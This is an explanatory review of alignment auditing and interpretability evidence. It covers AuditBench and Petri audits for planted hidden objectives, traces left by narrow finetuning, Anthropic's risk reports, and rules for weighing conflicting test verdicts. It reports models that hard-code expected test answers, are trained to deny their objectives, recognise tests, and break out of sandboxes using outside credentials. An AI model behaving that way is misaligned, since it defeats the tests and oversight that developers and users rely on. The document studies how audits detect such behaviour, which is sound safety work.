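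### Why a useful tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output, by itself, contained good clues to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check failed to help the agent. They called this the tool-to-agent gap and traced it to three causes.

The agent often doesn't use the tool, or uses it badly. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never called it. When it used prefilling, it often prefilled words the model would probably have produced anyway. The scaffolded versions do this part of the work for the agent, which explains why the same three techniques went from useless to best.

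Some tools also lead the agent away from strategies that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries spent their questions on ideas from Petri, such as whether the model tries to preserve itself. With Petri, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without it, but identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

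The third cause is that agents sometimes fail to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. The agent saw sparse autoencoder features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and never about the tests. In another case, the Petri summaries plainly described a model that grows more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery.

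Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Until then, a success rate depends on both the tool and its user, so a tool that fails when Haiku uses it might help a skilled person or a stronger agent.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and suppose the audit never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden objective, and an audit that finds 58.0% of them would miss 42. Those 42 would get a clean result along with the 900 models that have no hidden objective, so 4.5% of the models with clean results would have a hidden objective. If the audit found 35.5% instead, that share would be 6.7%.

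In general, if p is the starting probability and s the audit's sensitivity (the share of hidden objectives it finds), the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The table applies this to the AuditBench rates, always starting from 10%.

| Auditor and class of model | Sensitivity | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion, document-taught models | 84.6% | 1.7% |
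| Scaffolded text completion, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Scaffolded text completion, conversation-taught models | 31.4% | 7.1% |

The first and last rows use the same tool and differ only in how the model acquired the behaviour, which an auditor of a real system doesn't know. The starting probability matters just as much. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that the system has a hidden objective is still at 30% after a clean audit with a sensitivity of 58.0%.

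The assumption of no false alarms needs some defending, because the AuditBench agent always submits ten guesses and would do so even for a harmless model. The calculation applies only if someone checks each guess and rejects the wrong ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. If the guess is that a model withholds information when users might harm animals, the checker can write new prompts about farming and pest control and compare the answers with those of a similar model. An admission by the model isn't enough, because agents that steered models towards honesty often got them to confess to faults they didn't have.

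A confirmed finding changes the probability that a model has a hidden objective much more than a clean result does. With no false alarms, a finding raises that probability from 10% to 100%. Even if 5% of harmless models set off a false alarm, an audit of 1,000 models would flag 58 that have a hidden objective and 45 that don't, so a flag would raise the probability to 56%. A clean result would lower it only to 4.7%. This is because many models with a hidden objective pass the audit, but few harmless models fail it. A finding also gives people something specific to retest, so they can remove the remaining doubt with a few more prompts.

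How much a second clean audit helps depends on whether it could find an objective that the first one missed. If each audit had an independent 58% chance of finding the objective, a second clean result would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 4.5% to 1.9%. But if the tool always finds 58% of objectives and never finds the others, the second audit will repeat the first result and the probability will stay at 4.5%. The AuditBench agent falls between these two cases. With ordinary chat, it found the concern for animal welfare in nearly every run, but on the document-taught models with milder training against admissions, it found the scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 run out of 16. Changing tools helped far more than repetition would have, since agents with scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion found that scepticism in 15 runs out of 16.

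### Planted behaviours may be easier to find

These calculations assume that the rates from AuditBench carry over to a real system. The main reason they might not is that a behaviour planted by researchers may leave traces that a naturally arising one would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports such traces in 33 models that researchers had given narrow extra training, for example on false facts about baking cakes or on risky financial advice.

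Researchers ran each model that had received extra training, along with its unaltered original, on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to that training. They took the average difference between the two models' activations on the first five word fragments. When they translated that difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words still related to the topic of the training. For the cake model, the top words included "culinary".

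An AI agent then received these words, along with text that the model produced with the difference added to its activations. After asking the model five questions, the agent identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without this information identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit. Every training example shared one theme, so the models could do better in training by representing that theme all the time. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their training documents, as this explanation implies. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Training on varied conversations left few traces or none. If a hidden objective arose during such training, an auditor who had practised on planted behaviours might look for traces that don't exist.

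One reply is that researchers can remove most of the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding even a tenth as much unrelated text as original material reduced the traces considerably. When the amounts were equal, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. But in some models the mixing also weakened the false beliefs that the training was supposed to instil, and Minder and colleagues can't be sure that no other artefacts remain.

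AuditBench's results are consistent with this. AuditBench mixed ordinary conversations into the training of the conversation-taught models, and the tools that use internals hardly helped on those models. They did help on models taught from documents, at least with the milder training against admissions. The two groups also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the mixing caused the difference. None of the five tools compared a model with the original it was trained from, so the benchmark doesn't show how well Minder's method would work on its models.

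Training can also leave traces in what a model says. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models with implanted beliefs, when asked whether they have any surprising beliefs, often name the implanted one, because some of their training documents described it as surprising. An auditor who learned to ask this question would do well on models like these but might learn nothing from it about other models.

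### They may also be harder to find

Planting a behaviour in a model can make that behaviour harder to find, which would make audits look less effective than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training also damages a model's other abilities, and that this damage can hinder auditors. (A "model organism" is a model altered for research.) In one published set, the models had been trained to decide whether to buy a car and to answer in a single word. They gave no reasons when auditors asked for an explanation, so the auditors learned less from talking to them than they would have from talking to an ordinary chatbot.

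Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of those models with a method that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. Before retraining, the models had scored 85.7% as well as the unaltered model on a test of chat quality and 46.7% as well on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining recovered much of the loss on both. In the models whose chat quality and general knowledge improved most, the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate state into the words it would predict at that point, also got better at revealing the planted rule.

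Wang's team found the same pattern in a second set of 19 models with harmless quirks. The more general knowledge a model had kept, the better the logit lens revealed its quirk, with a correlation of 0.76. The models were few and related, and the researchers didn't claim that every tool responds in the same way. But the side effects of narrow training made the planted topic harder to read in these experiments, whereas in Minder's, narrow training made it easier to read from the activations.

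Simply marking down the AuditBench rates therefore won't correct them for naturally arising objectives. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such an objective might be more diffuse than a planted one, which could make it harder to find. But it could also be easier to find, because nobody will have trained the system specifically to deny it, as they did with all 56 of their models. They say they don't know which way of making a test model comes closest to a future system, and they recommend checking every auditing tool on many kinds of test model.

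AuditBench also differs from a developer's audit in ways unrelated to the planting of behaviours. Its agent knows that there is something to find, stops after writing 25,000 tokens, and runs on a small model. A developer's own auditors can search for longer with better tools, which should raise their sensitivity, but they don't know whether there is anything to find. The 14 behaviours are also a small sample of possible aims. The 896 runs behind each success rate accurately measure how often the agent finds these 14, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would find others.

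A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers and outside evaluators now rely heavily on automated audits with programs such as Petri, and they report the results in system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which another model criticises and revises the simulated conversations used in such audits to make them look more like real use. On all four models tested, the revised conversations looked more realistic than Petri's, and the models remarked less often that they might be in a test. Counting these remarks misses any suspicion that a model doesn't put into words.

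### What Anthropic concludes about its own models

Anthropic wrote in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk of sabotage, or that the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. It listed alignment audits among its safeguards and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a more carefully limited claim, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment means aims or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intends. Anthropic supports the claim with four others:

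- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- It is unlikely given the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

None of the four arguments is strong enough to support the conclusion alone, so the conclusion depends on their combined strength, which depends on how independent they are. Suppose each argument alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. Four independent arguments would then cut the odds by a factor of 81. But the last argument, experience with earlier models, is reassuring only if audits of those models would have caught the problem. If audits of the earlier and newer models shared a blind spot, the last argument would add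 nothing to the first, and the factor would be 27.

Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It claims that the expected harm is low, but not that severe cases are unlikely to exist undetected. It lists as limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Most people would count an aim that appears only in certain contexts as a hidden objective, so Anthropic's claim is narrower than "this system has no hidden objective".

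Anthropic has since raised its assessed risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

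The investigation of those break-ins also shows how a search can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident there in August.

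Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is only weak evidence that the scan is sensitive. A scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like.

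According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a team 24 hours to assess the model before staff could use it in agentic tools. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it also missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic found only by monitoring the model's use inside the company. The short review therefore had limited power to detect a hidden objective, though the missed behaviours don't show that the model had one.

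The newest of these models, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic again rated the risk as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, testing by outside organisations and interpretability research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic considers some of its arguments, including the one from the alignment assessment, weaker for this model because it is more capable. Anthropic kept its conclusions anyway, saying it had more support for them than it needed.

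Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the low rating, but he worries that describing each model's risk as a small change from the last one will lead Anthropic to keep using an argument after it is no longer believable. Anthropic could answer this objection more easily if it stated how much support each argument provides, because otherwise nobody can tell when the arguments stop providing more support than the rating needs.

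Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The drop from 39% to 3.1% may mean that training has largely removed the tendency to break out, or that the model has become better at recognising tests. The sandbox results alone fit both explanations.

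## How should conflicting verdicts be weighed for a given claim?

Suppose a lender uses a language model to screen loan applications, and its testers have three verdicts. On a large sample of new applications for loans under $20,000, the model's decisions nearly always follow the lender's written policy, so it passes the generalization test. The testers think the model divides debt by income and approves the loan if the result is below a limit. When they swap the internal state that represents this ratio between two applications, the decision changes as predicted in almost every trial, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is high. But when they ablate everything except the parts the proposed algorithm uses, the decisions get much worse, so the algorithm fails the ablation test.

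The lender wants to claim that the model will behave well on loans under $20,000, that it uses only this algorithm, and that it has no hidden objective. A majority vote of the tests supports all three claims by two to one, although the tests are clearly more relevant to some claims than to others.

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed several rules for weighing conflicting verdicts. Testers can accept a claim only if every test passes, or look for the kind of causal evidence that the claim needs. They can also judge each test by how well it serves the purpose at hand, or demand stronger evidence when a mistake would do serious harm.

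### Requiring every test to pass

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, accepts a claim about a circuit only if it passes three tests. Ablating the circuit must weaken the behaviour (necessity), patching its state into another run must transfer the behaviour (sufficiency), and both effects must hold when the language or style changes but the meaning doesn't (invariance).

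Long's example is a model that translates into French and has to choose between masculine, feminine and inclusive forms, such as the pronoun "iel". The testers have the same sentence in English, German and Spanish, and a circuit that they think carries the gender the translation should express. They run four kinds of trial:

- They ablate the circuit, and the model's preference for the inclusive form should drop by a set amount.
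- They overwrite the circuit's state with one from a sentence about a man, and the preference should move away from the inclusive form.
- They overwrite it with the state from a sentence that means the same in another language, and the preference should hardly change.
- They overwrite a different circuit, one that only registers which language the text is in, and again the preference should hardly change.

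The testers accept the circuit if the share of successful trials reaches a threshold in every language. They set the threshold by running the trials on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and choosing a value that few placebos reach.

The formula is looser than the description because it pools all trials into one score. Suppose a quarter of the trials are of each kind and the threshold is 70%. A circuit that fails every ablation trial and passes everything else scores 75%, so the testers accept it even though it isn't necessary. A circuit that does nothing can score 50%, because two of the four kinds of trial count as passed when nothing changes. Testers who want every requirement to hold need a separate threshold for each. Long's paper proposes a protocol but reports no results, so it gives no evidence of how well any threshold works.

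Requiring a claim to pass every test will also reject many true claims. If three independent tests each pass 90% of true claims, 27% of true claims fail at least one test. With ten such tests, 65% do. Calibrating on placebos doesn't help, because it limits only how many false claims get through. Long acknowledges that testers may reject a genuine circuit if they choose the sentences badly.

Wrongly accepting a safety claim usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, which is a reason to require a claim to pass every test. If three independent tests each pass 20% of false claims, only 0.8% of false claims would pass all three. A failed test can also show that the claim needs rewording. In network A, for example, neither of the duplicate hidden units is necessary by itself, but the two together are, so a claim that one unit is necessary would need to be reworded to cover the pair.

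Even so, testers who follow this rule can accept two rival answers. Each of Chen and colleagues' two circuits for the Mary-and-John task could pass as the place where the model performs the task. The result also depends on which tests the rule includes. A model with a hidden objective could pass every test of a known task. If the lender applied the rule to its claim about loans under $20,000, it would reject the claim because of how a heavily ablated model behaves, although no applicant will deal with that model. Long proposes the rule only for claims about mechanism, and for those claims the lender's ablation failure is at least relevant.

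### Matching the evidence to the claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims often fail to generalise because they go beyond their evidence. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests but can be made to comply by a "jailbreak" prompt.

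| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusing? | A tester can read refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting these activations change how often the model refuses? | Overwriting them changes refusals under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
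| Counterfactual | On one prompt that tricked the model, what change in the activations would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. In roughly half, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. For example, some papers reported a patching experiment and then wrote that a component "encodes" something, or referred to "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues present this as a pilot study, and the count depends on how they assigned everyday verbs to levels.

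The right level is the one the claim needs, which isn't always the highest. The lender's claim about loans under $20,000 is about how the model's decisions correlate with the applications it receives. A random sample of applications tests that directly, and patching would not test it better.

Researchers who take the pragmatic view, such as Google DeepMind's interpretability team, would object that a method is validated if it works on well-chosen test tasks, whatever its level. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed there and fail in real use. They point to classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features that stop working when the data change, and to edits of a model's knowledge that revert when someone rewords the question. This is a good reply to anyone who stops after one test task, but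 Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive testing partly addresses the problem and that nobody has yet checked whether their framework predicts failures in advance.

The top level raises a separate difficulty. Doctors can't rerun a patient's illness without the drug, so they can only estimate what would have happened. A tester can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and observe the result, because a language model usually computes the same activations from the same input. Joshi and colleagues could reply that this shows the effect of the edit, while a safety question is usually about something else, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous. To settle that question, the tester has to know what the activation represents and what else would have changed with it. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching gives the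 same answer as a counterfactual.

The ladder doesn't resolve the lender's conflict over the algorithm, because interchange interventions and ablations are both on its middle level. It shows only that neither test alone can establish the words "and nothing else".

### Judging a test by its purpose

A faithfulness score that sometimes misranks similar circuits can still be good enough to discard hopeless ones. The philosopher Wendy Parker develops this way of judging tools in *Model Evaluation* (2020). The paper is mainly about scientific models such as climate simulations, but its definitions also apply to other tools, including tests. Under the definition relevant here, a tool is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if someone who uses it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose.

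Whether a tool is adequate therefore depends on who uses it, how and in what circumstances, as well as on the tool itself. Parker gives the example of a simplified model that amplifies common errors in its starting data but may predict well when scientists estimate those data better. Likewise, the prompting techniques in AuditBench helped the auditing agent only when a second model wrote the prompts.

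Evaluators can sometimes test adequacy directly by trying the tool on a sample of the uses they care about, but often they can't. To judge whether a simulation of nuclear fallout is accurate enough without waiting for a reactor to leak, scientists can check how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places. However, good results on flat land are little evidence that the simulation will be accurate for a reactor among hills. Similarly, a tester can try an ablation test on networks with known mechanisms but must then allow for the ways in which the real model differs from them.

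One objection is that this asks too much, because evaluators often can't tell whether a tool is adequate. Parker answers that they can look for an easier purpose that is still useful. Climate models may not predict temperatures within a stated margin of error, but may still show which changes are possible. The lender's testers could likewise drop "and nothing else" and ask whether the algorithm accounts for most decisions.

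In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for evaluating data, because the people who produce data are often not the people who use them. In interpretability, a research team might choose an ablation method to study grammar, and a developer might later cite the result in a claim about dangerous requests. A defender of Parker's view can reply that the developer has to judge adequacy again for the new purpose. The developer can do this only if the team recorded its inputs and replacement values in enough detail.

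Parker also doesn't explain how to combine several results, but suggests that Bayesian or other statistical approaches might help. Parker notes that evaluators often leave this step implicit. Haasnoot and colleagues, for example, judged a model of the Rhine delta adequate for comparing water policies after answering yes to a series of questions about its design and performance, but didn't explain why those answers were enough.

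### Asking for more when mistakes cost more

No evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) concludes that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

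A simple version of this idea gives a threshold. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)A, and the expected cost of rejecting is pR. Accepting is cheaper when

p/(1 − p) > A/R

If wrongly accepting the claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, any probability above 50% that the claim is true is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is 19 times as bad, the probability has to exceed 95%, and if it is 999 times as bad, 99.9%.

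The usual objection is that scientists should only report how probable a claim is and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 92% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 92%. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele, 2012) agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends a stronger version, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

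Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists take risks on other people's behalf long before they report a probability. Her example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of cancer in rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

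A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which endangers public health. Calling them all cancers makes dioxin look more dangerous than it may be, which costs industry money. Regulators who see only the final counts can't weigh these risks. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules.

The lender's testers face a similar choice over the failed ablation. If they dismiss it as an artefact and report only the resulting probability, the managers won't know there was a risk to weigh.

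Douglas argues that values should help decide how much evidence is enough and which errors to guard against, but that they can't make a result support a hypothesis. This limit is meant to prevent wishful thinking. In the calculation, the harm from each kind of mistake therefore belongs in the threshold A/R, and the likelihood ratios should be the same whoever is harmed. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, connect this debate with adequacy for purpose and argue that scientific assessment may have to include goals that people don't usually count as scientific.

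### One set of verdicts, three claims

These rules work better together. The ladder helps identify which verdicts bear on a claim. Adequacy for purpose then depends on error rates, because a test serves a claim well if true claims usually pass it and false ones usually fail. The consequences of error determine how probable the claim has to be. The joint rule remains only as a veto, where one failed test defeats the claim, and this makes sense when a true claim would almost never fail that test.

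The table applies this to the lender's three verdicts. All the rates are invented, each claim starts at even odds, and the calculation treats the verdicts as independent given the claim. The entries for each test are likelihood ratios.

| Claim | Generalization test passed | High IIA | Ablation test failed | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will behave well on this range | 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 | 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 | 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 | 12.2 | 92% |
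| It uses this algorithm and nothing else | 0.95/0.60 = 1.6 | 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 | 0.10/0.70 = 0.14 | 0.51 | 34% |
| It has no hidden objective | 0.95/0.90 = 1.06 | 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 51% |

The generalization test counts most in judging the claim about the range, because a model that behaves badly there would seldom pass a test on a large sample from it. The failed ablation counts for little, because a model can follow the policy by a method the testers haven't understood. The odds are about 12 to 1 in favor of the claim, so the lender should accept it if wrongly accepting it would cost less than about 12 times as much as wrongly rejecting it.

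The generalization test helps much less with the claim about the algorithm, because a model that also uses postcodes might still follow the policy on most applications. The swap test helps a little more. Together they would raise the probability to 78%, but the failed ablation lowers it to 34%.

None of the tests looks for a hidden objective, so they barely change the probability of the third claim. The 51% reflects the starting probability, and someone who started at 90% would end at 90.5%. A clean audit with the best AuditBench tool would raise the probability from 50% to 70%.

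The 34% depends heavily on the assumption that a true mechanism fails the ablation test only 10% of the time. If it fails half the time, the ratio for the failure becomes 0.5/0.7, and the probability rises to 72%. The three verdicts together switch from counting against the claim to supporting it when the failure rate passes about 20%.

Half is high but not absurd. The test replaces the signals from most of the network, and Geng and colleagues found evidence that the unfamiliar signals this creates cause many misrankings of circuits. The testers may also have picked the wrong parts to keep. Méloux et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that methods for finding circuits gave very different circuits under nearly every source of variation they studied. Estimates of a component's importance also varied widely between inputs drawn from the same distribution.

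The independence assumption matters less here. Suppose 90% of the false claims that pass the swap test fail the ablation test, instead of 70%, perhaps because the two tests catch different mistakes. The probability then falls from 34% to 28%. If only 50% of them fail, because the tests miss the same mistakes, it rises to 42%.

The lender should therefore next find out whether the ablation failure is an artefact. The testers can first use fresh samples of applications to search for the relevant parts again, and repeat the ablation on what they find. They can then train several networks that use only the proposed algorithm, and run the same test on them. If 5 of 10 such networks fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 19% to 81%, and the probability of the claim is between 49% and 81%. Even this rough control would show that the failed ablation is weak evidence against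 the algorithm. If the failure rate were 1% in a much larger control, the probability would drop to 5%, and the lender should treat the failure as a veto.

### Which test leads and which can veto

The next table is based on the evidence so far. False claims seldom pass a leading test, and a test can veto a claim if true claims almost never fail it. A test adds little if its verdict would be about equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

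| Claim | Leading test | Test that can veto | Test that adds little |
|---|---|---|---|
| These parts produce the behaviour | Ablating the parts, then ablating everything else, because the claim predicts both results | A search for a circuit that works without them, because the claim says there is none | A faithfulness score alone, because rival circuits can score well too |
| The behaviour is gone | The planned edit followed by new prompts, because it tests the model the developer will release | Brief retraining with held-out examples, because fast recovery means the edit left the ability in place | Interchange interventions, because they test a network that still has all its parts |
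| The model uses this algorithm | Interchange interventions with a simple alignment map and an untrained copy as a control, because few rivals predict the same wrong answers | A new input on which the algorithm predicts a different answer from the one the network gives | Accuracy on familiar inputs, because rival algorithms agree there |
| It will behave well on new inputs | A generalization test on a random sample, because it measures the failure rate | A confirmed failure, if the claim says there are none | High IIA on familiar inputs, because other parts of the network may decide the answer on new ones |
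| It has no hidden objective | An alignment audit that finds planted objectives at a known rate | A confirmed hidden objective, however someone found it | Tests of known tasks, because a model with a hidden objective can pass them |

Experts would dispute several of these entries. On the first row, Long treats a drop in average performance across many ablation trials as evidence of necessity, but Joshi and colleagues regard necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, which an average can't establish. Finding a second circuit should also no longer be enough to reject a claim if the search often assembles circuits that the intact network never uses, because true claims would then be rejected.

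A company that keeps its weights private might object to letting a retraining test veto a safety claim, since outsiders can't retrain the model. The objection is fair if the claim covers only the model as released, but not if the company keeps training the model, because further training could accidentally restore the ability.

The row on algorithms is probably the most contested, because it relies on a preference for simple alignment maps, and Sutter and colleagues can't formally justify that preference. Researchers who take the pragmatic view might see no need for this claim, and would ask which decision depends on it.

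There is also disagreement about how far results from a sample of inputs apply to new ones. Joshi and colleagues would want to know which features of the model's workings have to stay the same for a result to carry over, while pragmatists would rather sample more widely. Huang and colleagues' results give some support to checking the mechanism as well as sampling, though only on tasks where someone has already verified part of the mechanism.

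On hidden objectives, the dispute is about whether a rate measured on planted objectives applies to ones that arise naturally. Someone who thinks those are much harder to find could put the audit's ratio near 1, which would put a clean audit in the last column too.

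## What should researchers report when verdicts conflict?

The lender's testers put the probability that their model uses only the proposed algorithm at 34%, but a different guess about one error rate would have made it 72%. Readers given only the 34% couldn't see how much it depended on that guess. The tests also rest on assumptions, and when two tests contradict each other about the same claim and chance can't explain it, at least one of those assumptions has failed. Readers can look for the failed assumption only if the report lists the assumptions behind each test.

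### The assumptions behind a test

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a test result supports the particular causal claim that someone draws from it. A trial that compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people, for example, may assume that one person's vaccination doesn't protect anyone else. If it does, the unvaccinated group benefits too, and the trial underestimates the vaccine. Economists customarily state such assumptions when they claim that one thing causes another. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They list the number that researchers usually report for each kind of test, and an assumption that the number doesn't check:

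| Test | Usual number | Unchecked assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | change in the output | the effect runs only through the proposed pathway | a dormant or parallel pathway carries it |
| Interchange interventions with a learned alignment map | interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) | the search found a real correspondence | the search learned a spurious map |
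| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | change in behaviour | the feature is a basic unit of the model's computation | another autoencoder divides the activations differently |
| Ablating a part that a probe points to | drop in performance | the information sits only in that part | the network also stores it elsewhere |

The failure in the third row has already happened. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues trained a larger and a smaller autoencoder on the same model and found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. A claim that "this feature causes the behaviour" may therefore depend on which autoencoder the researcher trained.

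### Two audits of published papers

Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions in ten papers from four areas of interpretability, with one person judging all ten. None had a section on them. Six discussed some assumptions informally and four discussed none. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The other two, which kept the score separate from the assumptions, were about how such scores fail. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

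In a larger audit, two people independently judged 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. Abstracts don't contain such sections, so the audit would have found none even if all 30 papers had one in the main text. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the audit covers only abstracts, yet they call the absence of these sections their robust finding. The evidence about main texts comes from one person's reading of the ten papers.

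The two judges also often disagreed about what they saw. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers. Chance alone would have produced just over 40% agreement, so κ was only 0.26. They agreed on whether a paper used a score in place of an assumption for 77% of papers (κ = 0.43). Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers made this substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could also mean that the abstracts were too short to judge or that the coding rules were vague.

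### A norm for disclosure

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because a causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs. Lin and Liu ask authors to:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
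4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes without it, or name a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss what remains of the conclusion if the main assumptions fail.

Under this norm, the paper that reported the 26-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task would have stated the assumption that the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task. Chen and colleagues' second circuit would then have been evidence against a stated assumption, and readers could have seen immediately which conclusions it put in doubt.

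Lin and Liu say the norm applies only to papers that make causal claims. This is their reply to the objection that interpretability is engineering and needs no causal vocabulary, because a team can check whether its monitor works or its model is safer. Under their exemption, an engineering team can simply describe what it built and measured. That is reasonable for a monitor, but it works less well for a developer who says that deleting certain attention heads removed a behaviour, which is a causal claim in ordinary words. People would also disagree about which papers are exempt, because the judges coded between 18 and 22 of the 30 abstracts as making their causal claims only implicitly.

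Lin and Liu also expect some authors to paste in boilerplate. They suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that could turn out false, and for tests of those assumptions, instead of checking that a section exists.

### How much would a rerun change?

Readers also need to know whether a second search would find the same circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* for EAP-IG, the search method that averages gradients over several steps. They measure the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. By this measure, Chen and colleagues' two circuits overlap by 4%, sharing 96 of 2,351 connections.

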